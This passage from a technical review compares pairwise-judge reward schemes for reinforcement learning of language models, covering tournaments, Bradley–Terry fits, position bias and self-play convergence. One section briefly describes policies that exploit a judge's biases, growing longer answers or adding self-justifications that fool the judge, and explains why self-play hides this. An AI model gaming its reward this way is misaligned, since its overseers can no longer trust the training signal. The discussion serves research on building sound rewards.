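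The judge's verdicts also became less informative. The system records a tie when the verdict flips with the order of the two responses, and the share of tied pairs rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70. If a response has only one opponent and ties, no other comparison can distinguish it. A round robin would also compare it with the other G − 2 responses in its group.

### Tournaments

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five formats for training agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, trained it further with groups of eight under each format, and measured how often its plans beat reference plans on 250 test queries. After fine-tuning alone, the model won 16.4% of the time.

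| Format | Who meets whom | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |
| Anchor | Every response meets one shared anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Responses with the same record so far | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Random bracket, out after two losses | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Bracket based on results against the anchor, out after one loss | 14 | 32.5% |

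The anchor is a response from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Using it as the opponent removes the randomness in the choice of opponent but introduces a bias, since the policy's responses are no longer compared with its own typical samples. Suppose the policy in the symmetric cycle writes A slightly more often than B or C. The self-play gradient is then close to zero, but the anchor is always A, which keeps pushing the policy towards C. Once C is the most common response, it becomes the anchor and pushes the policy towards B.

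Seeding is meant to keep good responses from eliminating each other early. The seeded format first compares every other response with the anchor to set the seeds, then pairs the top seed with the bottom one, the second with the second-last, and so on. Responses are ranked by how far they advance, and average scores from their earlier matches break ties between responses eliminated in the same round.

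In every format, ArenaRL converts the ranking into equally spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, then divides by their standard deviation. In groups of eight, the best response always gets an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the judge found large differences or almost none. This is the earlier problem with near-ties, and it also affects ArenaRL's round robin. Ranks and win rates agree exactly only if the judge's verdicts contain no cycles.

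Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded format estimates advantages almost as accurately as a round robin. Their experiment measures trained policies rather than advantages, so it doesn't quite test that conclusion. With 250 queries, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of roughly three percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap between the two formats.

ArenaRL's results on group size are stronger evidence for formats that use few comparisons. With groups of 16, the seeded format needs 30 comparisons, two more than a round robin of eight, and its win rate rose to 41.8%. Some of that gain may come from the larger batch, since each step used the same number of prompts but twice as many responses. Still, when judging is the bottleneck, it seems better to use extra comparisons on more responses than on more pairs of the same responses. GRPO with scores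 from the same judge stayed at 16.4%, although the judge received only the final answers in that setup and also received the reasoning and tool use in ArenaRL.

### Why a bracket is not a win rate

In a random bracket, the first round consists of separate pairs, so its results alone would give an unbiased estimate. Later rounds add bias because winners face other winners.

Suppose the judge is never wrong and its preferences are transitive, and let u be the share of the policy's responses that y beats. In a random bracket of eight, y wins its first match with probability u. To win two matches it must be better than three other responses, and to win all three it must be better than seven. Its expected number of wins is therefore

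u + u³ + u⁷.

Moving a sample from the 10th to the 50th percentile raises its expected number of bracket wins by 0.53, while moving it from the 50th to the 90th raises that number by 1.47, although both moves raise the win rate by 0.4. Counting bracket wins therefore rewards being the best of several samples, much like the objective that Takashiro and colleagues deliberately optimise. This may well be desirable, but the resulting gradient differs from the self-play gradient.

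The bias disappears at a policy where every response wins half the time. The first-round winners then have the same distribution as the entrants, so each response also wins half the time in later rounds. A random bracket that rewards the raw number of wins therefore has zero expected update at such an equilibrium, even when preferences are cyclic.

Seeding adds a further distortion because it makes the pairings depend on quality. In the earlier group of four, A's win rate against the other three was 80% and D's was 26.7%. If the seeding ranks the responses correctly, A meets D, its easiest opponent, in the first round. A then advances 90% of the time and D 10%. If the seeding comparisons are wrong, the bracket tends to reinforce their mistakes.

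### Repeating the tournament

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the seeding round with several knockout tournaments among the same eight responses, reshuffling the bracket each time. It counts each response's wins, rescales the counts so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0, and passes them to GRPO along with a reward for correct formatting. Each tournament takes seven comparisons.

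They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and scored it on Deep Research Bench.

| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Training hours, first epoch | Score, step 600 | Score, step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
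| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Three tournaments gave the best score at step 600 and the worst at step 1,100. Yang and colleagues suggest that different settings suit different stages of training. Luck is a simpler explanation, since each row is a single training run. If luck is the cause, differences of several points mean little.

When a different judge scored the step-600 models, all four tournament versions beat the round robin by between 3 and 8 points. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the tournament versions scored between 51.1 and 52.5, compared with 51.7 for the round robin. Skipping comparisons did no apparent harm in these runs, but there are too few runs to establish that tournaments are better. If they are, the extra weight they put on the best responses may be the reason. Averaging over more repeats of the tournament reduces the noise from the random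 draw, but the result approaches the skewed reward described above, not the win rate.

The number of comparisons is a poor guide to training time. Methods that scored each response on its own took about 11 hours. A single tournament took 48 hours longer, even though it used one fewer judge call than the scoring method with the fewest calls. Going from one tournament to four added only 13 hours.

A judge can also compare more than two responses at once. In another version of *Tournament-GRPO*, the judge reads four responses and picks two to advance, so a tournament among eight responses takes three calls. With eight tournaments per group, or 24 calls, this version scored only 41.2 at step 600 but 55.1 at step 1,100, the highest score at that step.

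### Filling in the missing comparisons

Another approach uses a statistical model to correct for unequal opponents. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematics training, where a program checks the answers. The judge compares the reasoning only in tied groups, where all answers get the same score and would otherwise produce no update.

Comparisons start as soon as responses arrive. The judge compares the second response with the first, and the third with both. It compares each later response with three earlier ones: the current best, worst and middle-ranked. A group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 comparisons, and a group of 16 needs at most 42.

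Raw win rates would be misleading here. A response that beats the current worst and loses to the current best has the same win rate as one that wins one of two matches against mediocre opponents. Reasoning Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model to the results, with a strength βᵢ for each response in place of a reward. A penalty of ½ Σ βᵢ² keeps the strengths finite when a response has won or lost all its matches. The method then rescales the strengths so that the best response gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.

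The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cycles. This does limited harm when every pair has been compared, but when comparisons are missing, the model infers their results by transitivity. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, and nobody compares A with C. The rewards become 1, 0.5 and 0, even if C would have beaten A. If the schedule had skipped a different pair in the same cycle, a different response would have come first. In a group of eight, the model infers the results of at least 10 of the 28 pairs this way.

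Rescaling the strengths to between 0 and 1 also makes the expected update differ from the self-play gradient, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. A simple fix would be to convert the strengths back into predicted win rates by averaging σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) over the other responses. These win rates stay close together when the responses are nearly equal.

The shortcut performed about as well as a full round robin. Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores over six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. The model averaged 46.3 when it was trained without a judge, 53.5 when the uninformative groups went to a full round robin, and 53.9 with the shortcut, which used live opponents and a Bradley–Terry fit. Each of the two judged versions scored higher on some benchmarks, so the 0.4-point difference between their averages is probably not meaningful.

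Choosing which groups to judge saved more comparisons than choosing which pairs to compare. Only 43% to 45% of groups went to the judge, so the round robin averaged 12.5 comparisons per group across all groups, and the live version averaged 7.7. Running a round robin on every group took 28 comparisons per group and scored lower, at 51.6. This saving depends on having a program that can tell apart the responses in the other groups, and purely preference-based training has no such program.

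### Comparing the schemes

With about one comparison per response, the ring has the strongest theoretical case because it is unbiased and its noise falls as the group grows. But none of these experiments tested it, and the tournament results suggest that some bias towards the best responses does no obvious harm. The table assumes that the judge sees each pair once, so judging both orders to cancel position bias doubles every count.

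| Scheme | Judgements, G = 8 | Judgements, G = 16 | Bias relative to the self-play gradient | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full round robin with win rates | 28 | 120 | None | Opponent noise falls as 1/G |
| Ring | 8 | 16 | None | Falls as 1/G, but each response has only two comparisons |
| Random shared opponent (BRPO) | 7 | 15 | None, if ties score 0 and no groups are dropped | Opponent noise does not fall with G |
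| Greedy anchor | 7 | 15 | Favours responses that beat the greedy one | No noise from the choice of opponent, but one comparison per response |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | Opponents depend on earlier results | Few comparisons per response |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | Later opponents are stronger for winners | Luck of the draw |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | Exaggerates differences found in the seeding | Errors in the seeding |
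| M random knockouts (Tournament-GRPO) | 7M | 15M | Extra weight on the best responses | Luck of the draw falls as M grows |
| Live opponents with Bradley–Terry fit | Up to 18 | Up to 42 | Assumes transitivity and rescales near-ties | Errors in the inferred comparisons |

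## Comparisons versus scores, and errors in the judge

Comparing responses takes at least about as many judge calls as scoring each response once, and most comparison schedules take several times more. Comparisons are therefore worth using only if they improve training. When a study finds an improvement, it may be because the judge is more accurate when it sees two responses side by side. The objective may also be better, since a win rate ignores margins. Or the advantages may have a different scale, in which case changing the normalisation or learning rate could produce the same improvement. Most studies change all three at once, so their results don't show which one is responsible.

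### Better judgements or a better objective?

Language models seem to judge responses more accurately when they compare them. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, reports that judging two responses together improved accuracy at picking the preferred one by up to 18% over scoring them separately. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) measured a gap of 7 to 10 percentage points, which was wider for the stronger judge.

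Yu also tested the objective without a fallible judge. In six simulated environments, some policies learned from the true numerical returns and others only from which of two attempts had the higher return. The two groups showed no detectable difference when both gave credit at the same level of detail. Turning an accurate reward into comparisons therefore makes little difference.

Comparisons and scores favour different options when failures are rare but severe. In Yu's example, one option always earns 0, while the other earns 1 with probability 90% and −20 otherwise. The second option wins 90% of the time, although its average is −1.1. Comparisons favour it, and GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation also favoured it in all 20 runs. Only scores without this division led to the option with the higher average. Because original GRPO already behaves partly like a comparison objective,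 it is a poor baseline for measuring what comparisons add.

### Pref-GRPO and its control

The most informative experiment on this question comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, with groups of eight images per prompt. When they used scores from a reward model as rewards, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. Training with HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, and quality collapsed around step 160. Training with UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark.

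Pref-GRPO describes an "illusory advantage" that arises when similar images get nearly equal scores and dividing by the standard deviation inflates the gaps. Its method instead uses a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare every pair of images in the group, and GRPO takes each image's win rate as its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the gaps between nearly tied win rates.

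This changes both the judge and the reward, so Wang and colleagues added a control. They scored the images with UnifiedReward as before, but converted the scores into win rates by counting how many of the other images each image outscored.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
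| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Judging by sample images, the conversion alone substantially reduced the drift towards darkness. The reward model was the same, so a better judge can't explain this. But the conversion accounts for only 0.7 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point gain over using scores on UniGenBench, and 0.9 of 3.3 on GenEval. The rest came with the new judge and may not be due to comparing, because that judge also reasons before it answers.

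The illusory advantage does not convincingly explain the control's success. Wang and colleagues point out that win rates vary more than scores within a group, but Pref-GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too, which removes this difference. After the division, the squared advantages in a group average 1 whatever the rewards were.

Converting scores to win rates changes the spacing between advantages. Suppose seven images score 3.00, 3.01 and so on up to 3.06, and an eighth scores 3.40. With scores, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.62 and the other seven lie between −0.62 and −0.13. With win rates, the eighth gets 1.53 and the others range from −1.53 to 1.09. The conversion amplifies the trivial differences, but it limits the reward for an extreme score. That limit seems a likelier reason for the slower drift. A run on scores without division by the standard deviation would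 help to settle this, but the experiments don't include one.

The limit might help text models too, but it can't remove a consistent bias. If a reward model always scores darker images higher, darker images still win every comparison. This setting may also favour win rates more than text would, because all eight images start from the same random noise and so resemble one another. The evaluation was reasonably independent. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded UniGenBench, and on a sample of 400 checks it agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time. The table omits the paper's UnifiedReward scores because UnifiedReward is closely related to the training judge.

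Comparing every pair took less time than you would expect from the number of calls. It raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16.

### Ranking-based rewards for language models

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained two judges on the same 40,500 human preferences to make them easier to compare. One was an ordinary scalar reward model, and the other wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two responses. The team used each judge to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and groups of eight.

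The reasoning judge supplied rewards in three ways. The baseline used the judge's probability that a response beats the policy's greedy response. Self-competitive ranking counted a response's wins within its group. Anchor-guided ranking counted its wins against eight responses that a fixed reference model had written in advance. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter judges and a policy that reasons before answering.

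| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating the greedy response | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |

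Wang and colleagues conclude that generative judges should rank responses rather than score them. However, their "scoring" baseline also compares responses, using one shared opponent. After the judge writes out its reasoning, the win probability it gives a response is usually close to 0 or 1, so each response effectively gets one win or loss. The ranking methods use seven or eight opponents. The differences in the table therefore reflect the number of opponents more than the choice between comparisons and scores.

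A second test, with 3-billion-parameter judges, supports this reading. The baseline got as many judge calls as the ranking methods but used them to repeat the same comparison. It reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with majority votes and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4 for counting wins within the group. Repeating a comparison reduces noise in the judge's verdict, but the result still depends on a single opponent.

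Comparing the scalar model with the baseline comes closest to isolating the judge's effect. The baseline scored 2.6 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on WildBench, MMLU-Redux and MATH-500. GPT-4o selected the checkpoints and GPT-5 judged the final head-to-head tests, so the training judge did not grade the policy it was used to train.

The full method also repairs cycles by overriding the verdicts with the weakest support, so that the responses form a single ranking. Adding this repair to the within-group method raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. The gains suggest that many of the cycles were the judge's mistakes, but the repair would also erase any cycles that reflect real preferences.

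### Role-playing and reference answers

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play characters. Their method, PPR-GDE, splits each group of eight responses into four random pairs and has the judge compare each pair in both orders. It discards a pair when the two verdicts disagree, and adds a bonus for responses whose meaning is far from the average of their subgroup. The GRPO baseline used a judge that scored each response from 0 to 5 in whole numbers.

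With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 4.99 out of 5 for matching the character's style, against 4.88 for GRPO. When comparisons were used without the diversity bonus, the gap from plain GRPO was only 0.09. This is a fairer test of comparisons than the ablation that replaced them with scores but kept the bonus, which cut the result to 4.22. GRPO also uses scores and did far better without the bonus, so scores alone don't explain the drop. The likely problem is that when most responses get the same whole-number score, the bonus supplies nearly all of the differences between them.

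Even this small gap is uncertain, because the judges had different instructions. Only the scoring prompt prohibited self-evaluation and attempts to influence the judge. A language model also did the grading, and Cao and colleagues name neither that model nor the training judge, so they may be the same model. A separate reward model, BaichuanCharRM, graded the multi-turn conversations. It scored PPR-GDE higher than GRPO by 0.02 points at 3 billion parameters and by 0.16 and 0.18 at smaller sizes.

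*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairwise-RL, which compares each response with a reference answer. The reference is chosen by sampling several answers from the model before reinforcement learning and keeping the one that a scalar reward model rates highest. The reward for PPO is the judge's probability that the response beats the reference. Because the reference is fixed, this is the IPO objective with a different optimiser.

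With a 70-billion-parameter model, the overall score on internal tests rose from 50.9 with ordinary PPO to 52.3. Scores improved on six of eight public benchmarks, including a graduate-level science test (52.1 to 55.1), but fell on coding (47.4 to 45.9). These benchmarks have checkable answers, so the training judge did not grade them. The pairwise judge was also more accurate than a scalar one on two of three test sets, including one with prompts like those in its training data (69.5% against 65.8%).

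Part of the gain may have come from letting the critic read the reference answer. In tests on a smaller model, hiding the reference from the critic lowered the reasoning score from 39.5 to 36.8 and the coding score from 18.9 to 15.8. The reference is independent of the sampled response, so using it in a baseline adds no bias, although Xu and colleagues worried that a critic with information the policy lacks would distort the gradient. Errors in the critic can still bias the token-by-token credit. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which gives the final reward a weight of only 0.6% at a token 100 places earlier, so the critic supplies most of the credit in a long response.

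Choosing the reference from more candidates helped up to a point. The smaller model averaged 39.2 with a single random sample as the reference, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues suspect that picking from more candidates mostly finds responses that the scalar model overrates.

### The case for scores

Scores need fewer judge calls than comparisons, and a response's score doesn't depend on which other responses it is compared with. *Think Before You Score* (2026) used scores to train image generators for these reasons, and because smaller judges often gave contradictory verdicts when the order of two candidates changed. As a compromise, it trained the judge on comparisons but had it output scores.

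*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did the same for text. Its judge writes a critique of a single response and then a score. In training, it scores the preferred and the rejected response from a human comparison several times each, and earns a reward whenever a score falls on the correct side of the other response's average. With the same training data and a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on two judge benchmarks was 71.6% for a scalar Bradley–Terry model, 77.1% for IRPM and 77.7% for a pairwise judge that also reasons. Most of the pairwise judge's improvement over the scalar model therefore didn't require seeing two responses at once.

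IRPM also worked as a training reward. Training with it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test with checkable answers. The model scored lower when trained with RRM, a pairwise judge that made 32 comparisons per prompt, while IRPM gave eight scores. When Song and colleagues averaged four IRPM scores per response to match the number of calls, accuracy rose to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. The judges had different training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of using scores instead of comparisons. The evidence that IRPM saves time is clearer. Judging took 210 seconds per step with IRPM and 560 with a pairwise judge, which saved 61 hours of reinforcement learning but required 22 extra hours to train the judge.

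Scores also have weaknesses. IRPM gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs, although averaging two scores cut this to 2.3%. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines how judges that pick a score from a list can favour certain positions in the list.

The best-supported explanation for the gains from comparisons is a better judge. This is a weaker reason to use comparisons than it seems, because a judge trained on comparisons can also be good at scoring. The objective has a smaller effect, visible mainly when policies exploit extreme scores. None of these studies isolates the effect of the advantages' scale.

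### Splitting the judge's output

The derivations so far mostly assumed an antisymmetric judge. For a real judge, let J(y, y') be the probability that it picks y when y comes first in its prompt. We can always write

J(y, y') − 1/2 = K̂(y, y') + c(y, y'),

where

K̂(y, y') = ½[J(y, y') − J(y', y)] and c(y, y') = ½[J(y, y') + J(y', y) − 1].

The antisymmetric part, K̂, measures which response the judge prefers after the effect of order is removed. The symmetric part, c, measures how much the judge favours the first position for that pair. If the judge picks A 70% of the time when A comes first and B 50% of the time when B comes first, then K̂(A, B) = 0.1 and c(A, B) = 0.1. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses the same split for verdicts on a scale from −2 to 2. One judge, DeepSeek, had an average preference of −0.52 and an average position bias of −0.33. Position bias dominated the verdicts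 of another judge, Nemotron.

Position bias varies widely between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed 1,200 pairs in both orders to each of four judges. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times for 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 53%. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has almost no position bias and that Claude-Haiku-4.5 has a strong bias toward the second position. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), changing the order moved one 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on an instruction-following test by 46.2 points.

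### When position bias enters the gradient

If the code computes each response's win rate from prompts that list it first, the expected update is E[s(y) K̂(y, y')] + E[s(y) c(y, y')]. The second term is zero if c is the same for every pair, because s(y) averages to zero. But position probably affects the judge's choice most when the responses are hard to distinguish, which makes c larger for similar responses. Since c is symmetric, the second term is half the gradient of c's average over pairs of the policy's samples, so training rewards the policy for writing responses that resemble one another.

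This can reverse the update. In the earlier toy case, the policy writes A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. Suppose the judge above, with K̂(A, B) = c(A, B) = 0.1, picks the first of two identical responses 90% of the time, so c = 0.4 for those pairs. Subtracting the group mean leaves the antisymmetric part unchanged and multiplies the symmetric part by (G − 2)/G. The table shows expected updates multiplied by 1,000, and positive values favour A, the better response.

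| Baseline | From the preference | From position bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1/2 | 18.8 | −28.1 | −9.4 |
| Group mean, G = 2 | 18.8 | 0 | 18.8 |
| Group mean, G = 4 | 18.8 | −14.1 | 4.7 |
| Group mean, G = 8 | 18.8 | −21.1 | −2.3 |
| Group mean, G = 64 | 18.8 | −27.2 | −8.5 |

B is more common, so it is compared with more copies of itself and gets more of the undeserved wins. The group mean helps in small groups but has little effect in large ones. A leave-one-out baseline gives the same balance between the two parts.

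### Restoring antisymmetry

The fix that needs the fewest judge calls is to judge each pair once, in random order, and give one response P and the other 1 − P. Averaged over both orders, the expected credit for y is exactly 1/2 + K̂(y, y'), so position bias only adds noise. Yu proves the corresponding result for multi-step tasks, provided the order doesn't depend on what the policy did. It's easy to break this condition by accident. For example, if the software places responses in the order they finish, short responses will tend to come first, and position bias becomes a length bias.

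The other repair is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This doubles the number of calls but cancels c for every pair instead of only on average. Pairwise-RL does this, which guarantees that a response identical to the reference gets exactly 1/2. For yes/no verdicts, the average also has a variance c²/2 lower than the average of two verdicts on the same pair in random order. With K̂ = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the variance is 0.075 instead of 0.12. If the bias is mild, the extra call is probably better used on a new pair.

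PPR-GDE's rule gives the same average if disagreements count as zero, because two conflicting verdicts cancel. Discarding disagreements instead and averaging over the pairs that remain gives a prompt with one such pair as much weight as a prompt with four. With the judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, this would discard between a quarter and a half of all pairs.

Neither repair recovers the preference an unbiased judge would have reported. Suppose a judge would prefer y 80% of the time without position bias, but the first position adds 2 to a response's log-odds of winning and the second subtracts 2. The judge then picks y 97% of the time when y comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 66%, so y still wins, but by a smaller margin. The repairs also don't correct errors that are antisymmetric, such as random mistakes or a preference for long answers.

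### Random mistakes

If the judge reverses each verdict with probability ε, independently of the responses, the average centred preference becomes (1 − 2ε)K. The update keeps its direction but shrinks, by 20% when ε is 0.1 and by half when it is 0.25. The noise in each verdict doesn't shrink, so at ε = 0.25 the same relative precision needs about four times as many verdicts. With a fixed KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation, halving the preference has the same effect on the final policy as doubling β.

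Pref-GRPO tolerated random mistakes fairly well. Reversing 10% of the verdicts during training lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9, still above every run that used scores. Yu found that reversing 25% at random made training collapse, but the same error rate did little damage when the errors were concentrated near ties. Such errors leave the clear comparisons almost intact and don't change which response the judge prefers on average.

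Near-ties can still be a problem when the judge has only near-ties to compare. Yu also trained policies on a landing task using only a language model's comparisons, with a written requirement that the usual reward omits. The policies learned to meet the requirement in all five runs, but they landed far less often than policies trained on error-free comparisons. Early in training, almost all attempts failed in similar ways, and the judge's choices between them were little better than chance.

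### Consistent tastes and exploitation

A consistent bias in the judge changes the training objective. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but adds 0.2 to a response's reward for every 100 words. If two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, the longer one wins 65% of the time. These preferences are antisymmetric and free of cycles, so they don't look like errors. Training then maximises quality plus the length bonus, and using larger groups or more comparisons only gives a more accurate estimate of this wrong objective.

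*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a judge's preference for certain kinds of presentation without outside information, such as a few trusted labels. Among the 15 judges it tested, the bias towards long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones. Training requires many judge calls, so developers often use cheap judges, which are the most likely to have this bias.

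Even a mild bias can matter because it accumulates over training. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7% of comparisons. Suppose this came entirely from a preference for length, and a policy starts out equally likely to give a short or a long answer of equal quality. Trained on undivided win rates with β = 0.04, it would end up giving the long answer 72% of the time. With β = 0.001, the value used in both PPR-GDE and Pairwise-RL, it would almost always give the long one.

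PPR-GDE tries to correct for length by multiplying each winner's reward by the ratio of the shortest winner's length in the group to that winner's length. This discourages a response from being longer than the other winners, but it doesn't discourage the whole group from getting longer together. In the paper's example of a reply written as the poet Li Bai, GRPO's answer is a couple of short sentences, while PPR-GDE's is eleven lines, including stage directions.

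Self-play makes this kind of exploitation hard to notice. When scores are the reward, a suspicious rise can be a warning, as it was with the darkening images. In self-play, a group's average win rate is always 1/2, so it can't provide that warning. Once every response uses a trick that fools the judge, such as the self-justifications in the Writing-Zero runs, comparisons within the group can't reveal it, and only the KL penalty pushes the policy back. Detecting the trick requires people or a different judge to compare the policy's responses with those of an earlier version.

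A fixed opponent offers some protection against a judge's bias toward longer answers, because the policy's probability of winning saturates. Under Bradley–Terry, the incentive to add another hundred words is about a fifth as strong when the policy wins 95% of the time as when it wins half the time. In self-play, the incentive doesn't weaken because the opponents' answers grow longer too.

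## Whether self-play training converges

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a response's reward stays the same throughout training, so the policy eventually converges if the gradients are accurate and the steps are small. In self-play, the reward is a win rate against the current policy, which changes at every step. The policy can therefore cycle without converging, even when the gradients are exact.

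### Why the policy can circle

In the three-response cycle with 80% preferences, the uniform policy is the equilibrium. If training follows SPPO's underlying rule with exact win rates and step size η, and the policy produces A slightly too often, the probability of C rises, then that of B, then that of A again.

Let δ be the gap between the policy and the uniform policy, written as a vector of three numbers, and let K be the table of centred preferences. The centred win rates are then Kδ. Because K changes sign when its arguments are swapped, δ · Kδ = 0, so the update is at right angles to the gap. Each step therefore starts along a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside it. Close to the uniform policy, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²a²/3), where a is the centred preference, here 0.3. With η = 1, the distance grows by 1.5% per round. A full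 lap takes about 37 rounds and leaves the policy 1.7 times as far from equilibrium. A smaller η slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

A KL penalty adds an inward pull. The rule becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1−ηβ} π_ref(y)^{ηβ} exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

and the factor per round becomes √((1 − ηβ)² + η²a²/3). With β = 0.04 and η = 1, the distance now shrinks by about 2.5% per round. It still grows if η exceeds roughly 2.5, so a weak penalty requires small steps.

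### The average of all past policies

Without a penalty, the classical guarantees concern the average policy π̄, which picks one of the T past policies at random and answers with it. Since P(π_t ≻ π_t) is always 1/2, any response y satisfies

P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 = (1/T) Σ_t [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(π_t ≻ π_t)].

The sum on the right is the regret, which is how many more comparisons the player would have won by writing y in every round against the same opponents. A no-regret method makes this sum grow more slowly than T, so y's advantage over the average policy shrinks to zero. For SPPO's rule with a well-chosen η, the regret grows like √T and the advantage shrinks like 1/√T. The individual policies can keep cycling while their average converges to a point inside the cycle.

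Deploying that average means keeping every past policy. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand past policies take up 14 terabytes. Averaging the models' parameters takes much less storage, but it gives a different policy because a network's output isn't linear in its parameters. Munos and colleagues tried a version of this, training against a moving average of past parameters. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the two averaged policies beat plain self-play only 46% and 49% of the time. Developers therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

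### A theorem for the self-play gradient

Tiapkin and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for the self-play gradient, and hence for online IPO, when a policy has shared parameters. They measure a policy's suboptimality by how far the best opponent's payoff in the KL-regularised game exceeds 1/2. The theorem assumes the following:

- Moving the parameters by a distance d changes the response probabilities by at most Gd in total.
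- The gradient of the objective against a fixed opponent changes at a rate of at most L.
- The squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the suboptimality, apart from a small error, so training cannot stall at a bad policy (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition).
- Any projection or clipping of the policy after a step does not increase the suboptimality.
- The gradient estimate has little bias, and extreme errors are rare.

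The theorem also requires βm ≥ G². With exact gradients and a step size of 1/(2L), each step then multiplies the suboptimality by at most 1 − m/(4L), down to a floor set by the small error in the third assumption.

The extra condition is that regularisation must be strong relative to how easily the policy changes. Each step changes the opponent, and the best reply to the opponent changes by an amount proportional to 1/β. If β is small, a step that improves the policy against its old opponent may leave it further from the best reply to the new one.

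This condition is demanding. With three responses, each with its own parameter, and a uniform reference model, m is β/3 near the uniform policy and G² is 8/27, so β has to be at least 0.94. At β = 1, if the judge prefers one of two responses 80% of the time, online IPO produces that response only 57% of the time. The required β is the same however weak the cycle is, even though small exact steps near the uniform policy spiral inwards for any positive β. Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition reflects a real instability or a limitation of the proof. In this example it reflects a limitation of the proof, but the question is open for networks with shared parameters, and Tiapkin and colleagues' small-β runs did not improve steadily.

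### Why noise costs more against a moving opponent

On a fixed objective, a random error of size e in the gradient adds about γ²e² to the suboptimality, where γ is the step size. In standard proofs, γ shrinks like 1/t, so the amount added at step t falls like 1/t², which is fast enough for convergence.

In self-play, the error also changes the opponent, and therefore the best reply that defines the suboptimality. Tiapkin and colleagues bound the resulting increase in suboptimality by a term of order γe². With γ shrinking like 1/t, this term falls only like 1/t, which leaves a permanent floor on the suboptimality. They therefore increase the batch size in proportion to t, so that e² also falls like 1/t and the term again falls like 1/t².

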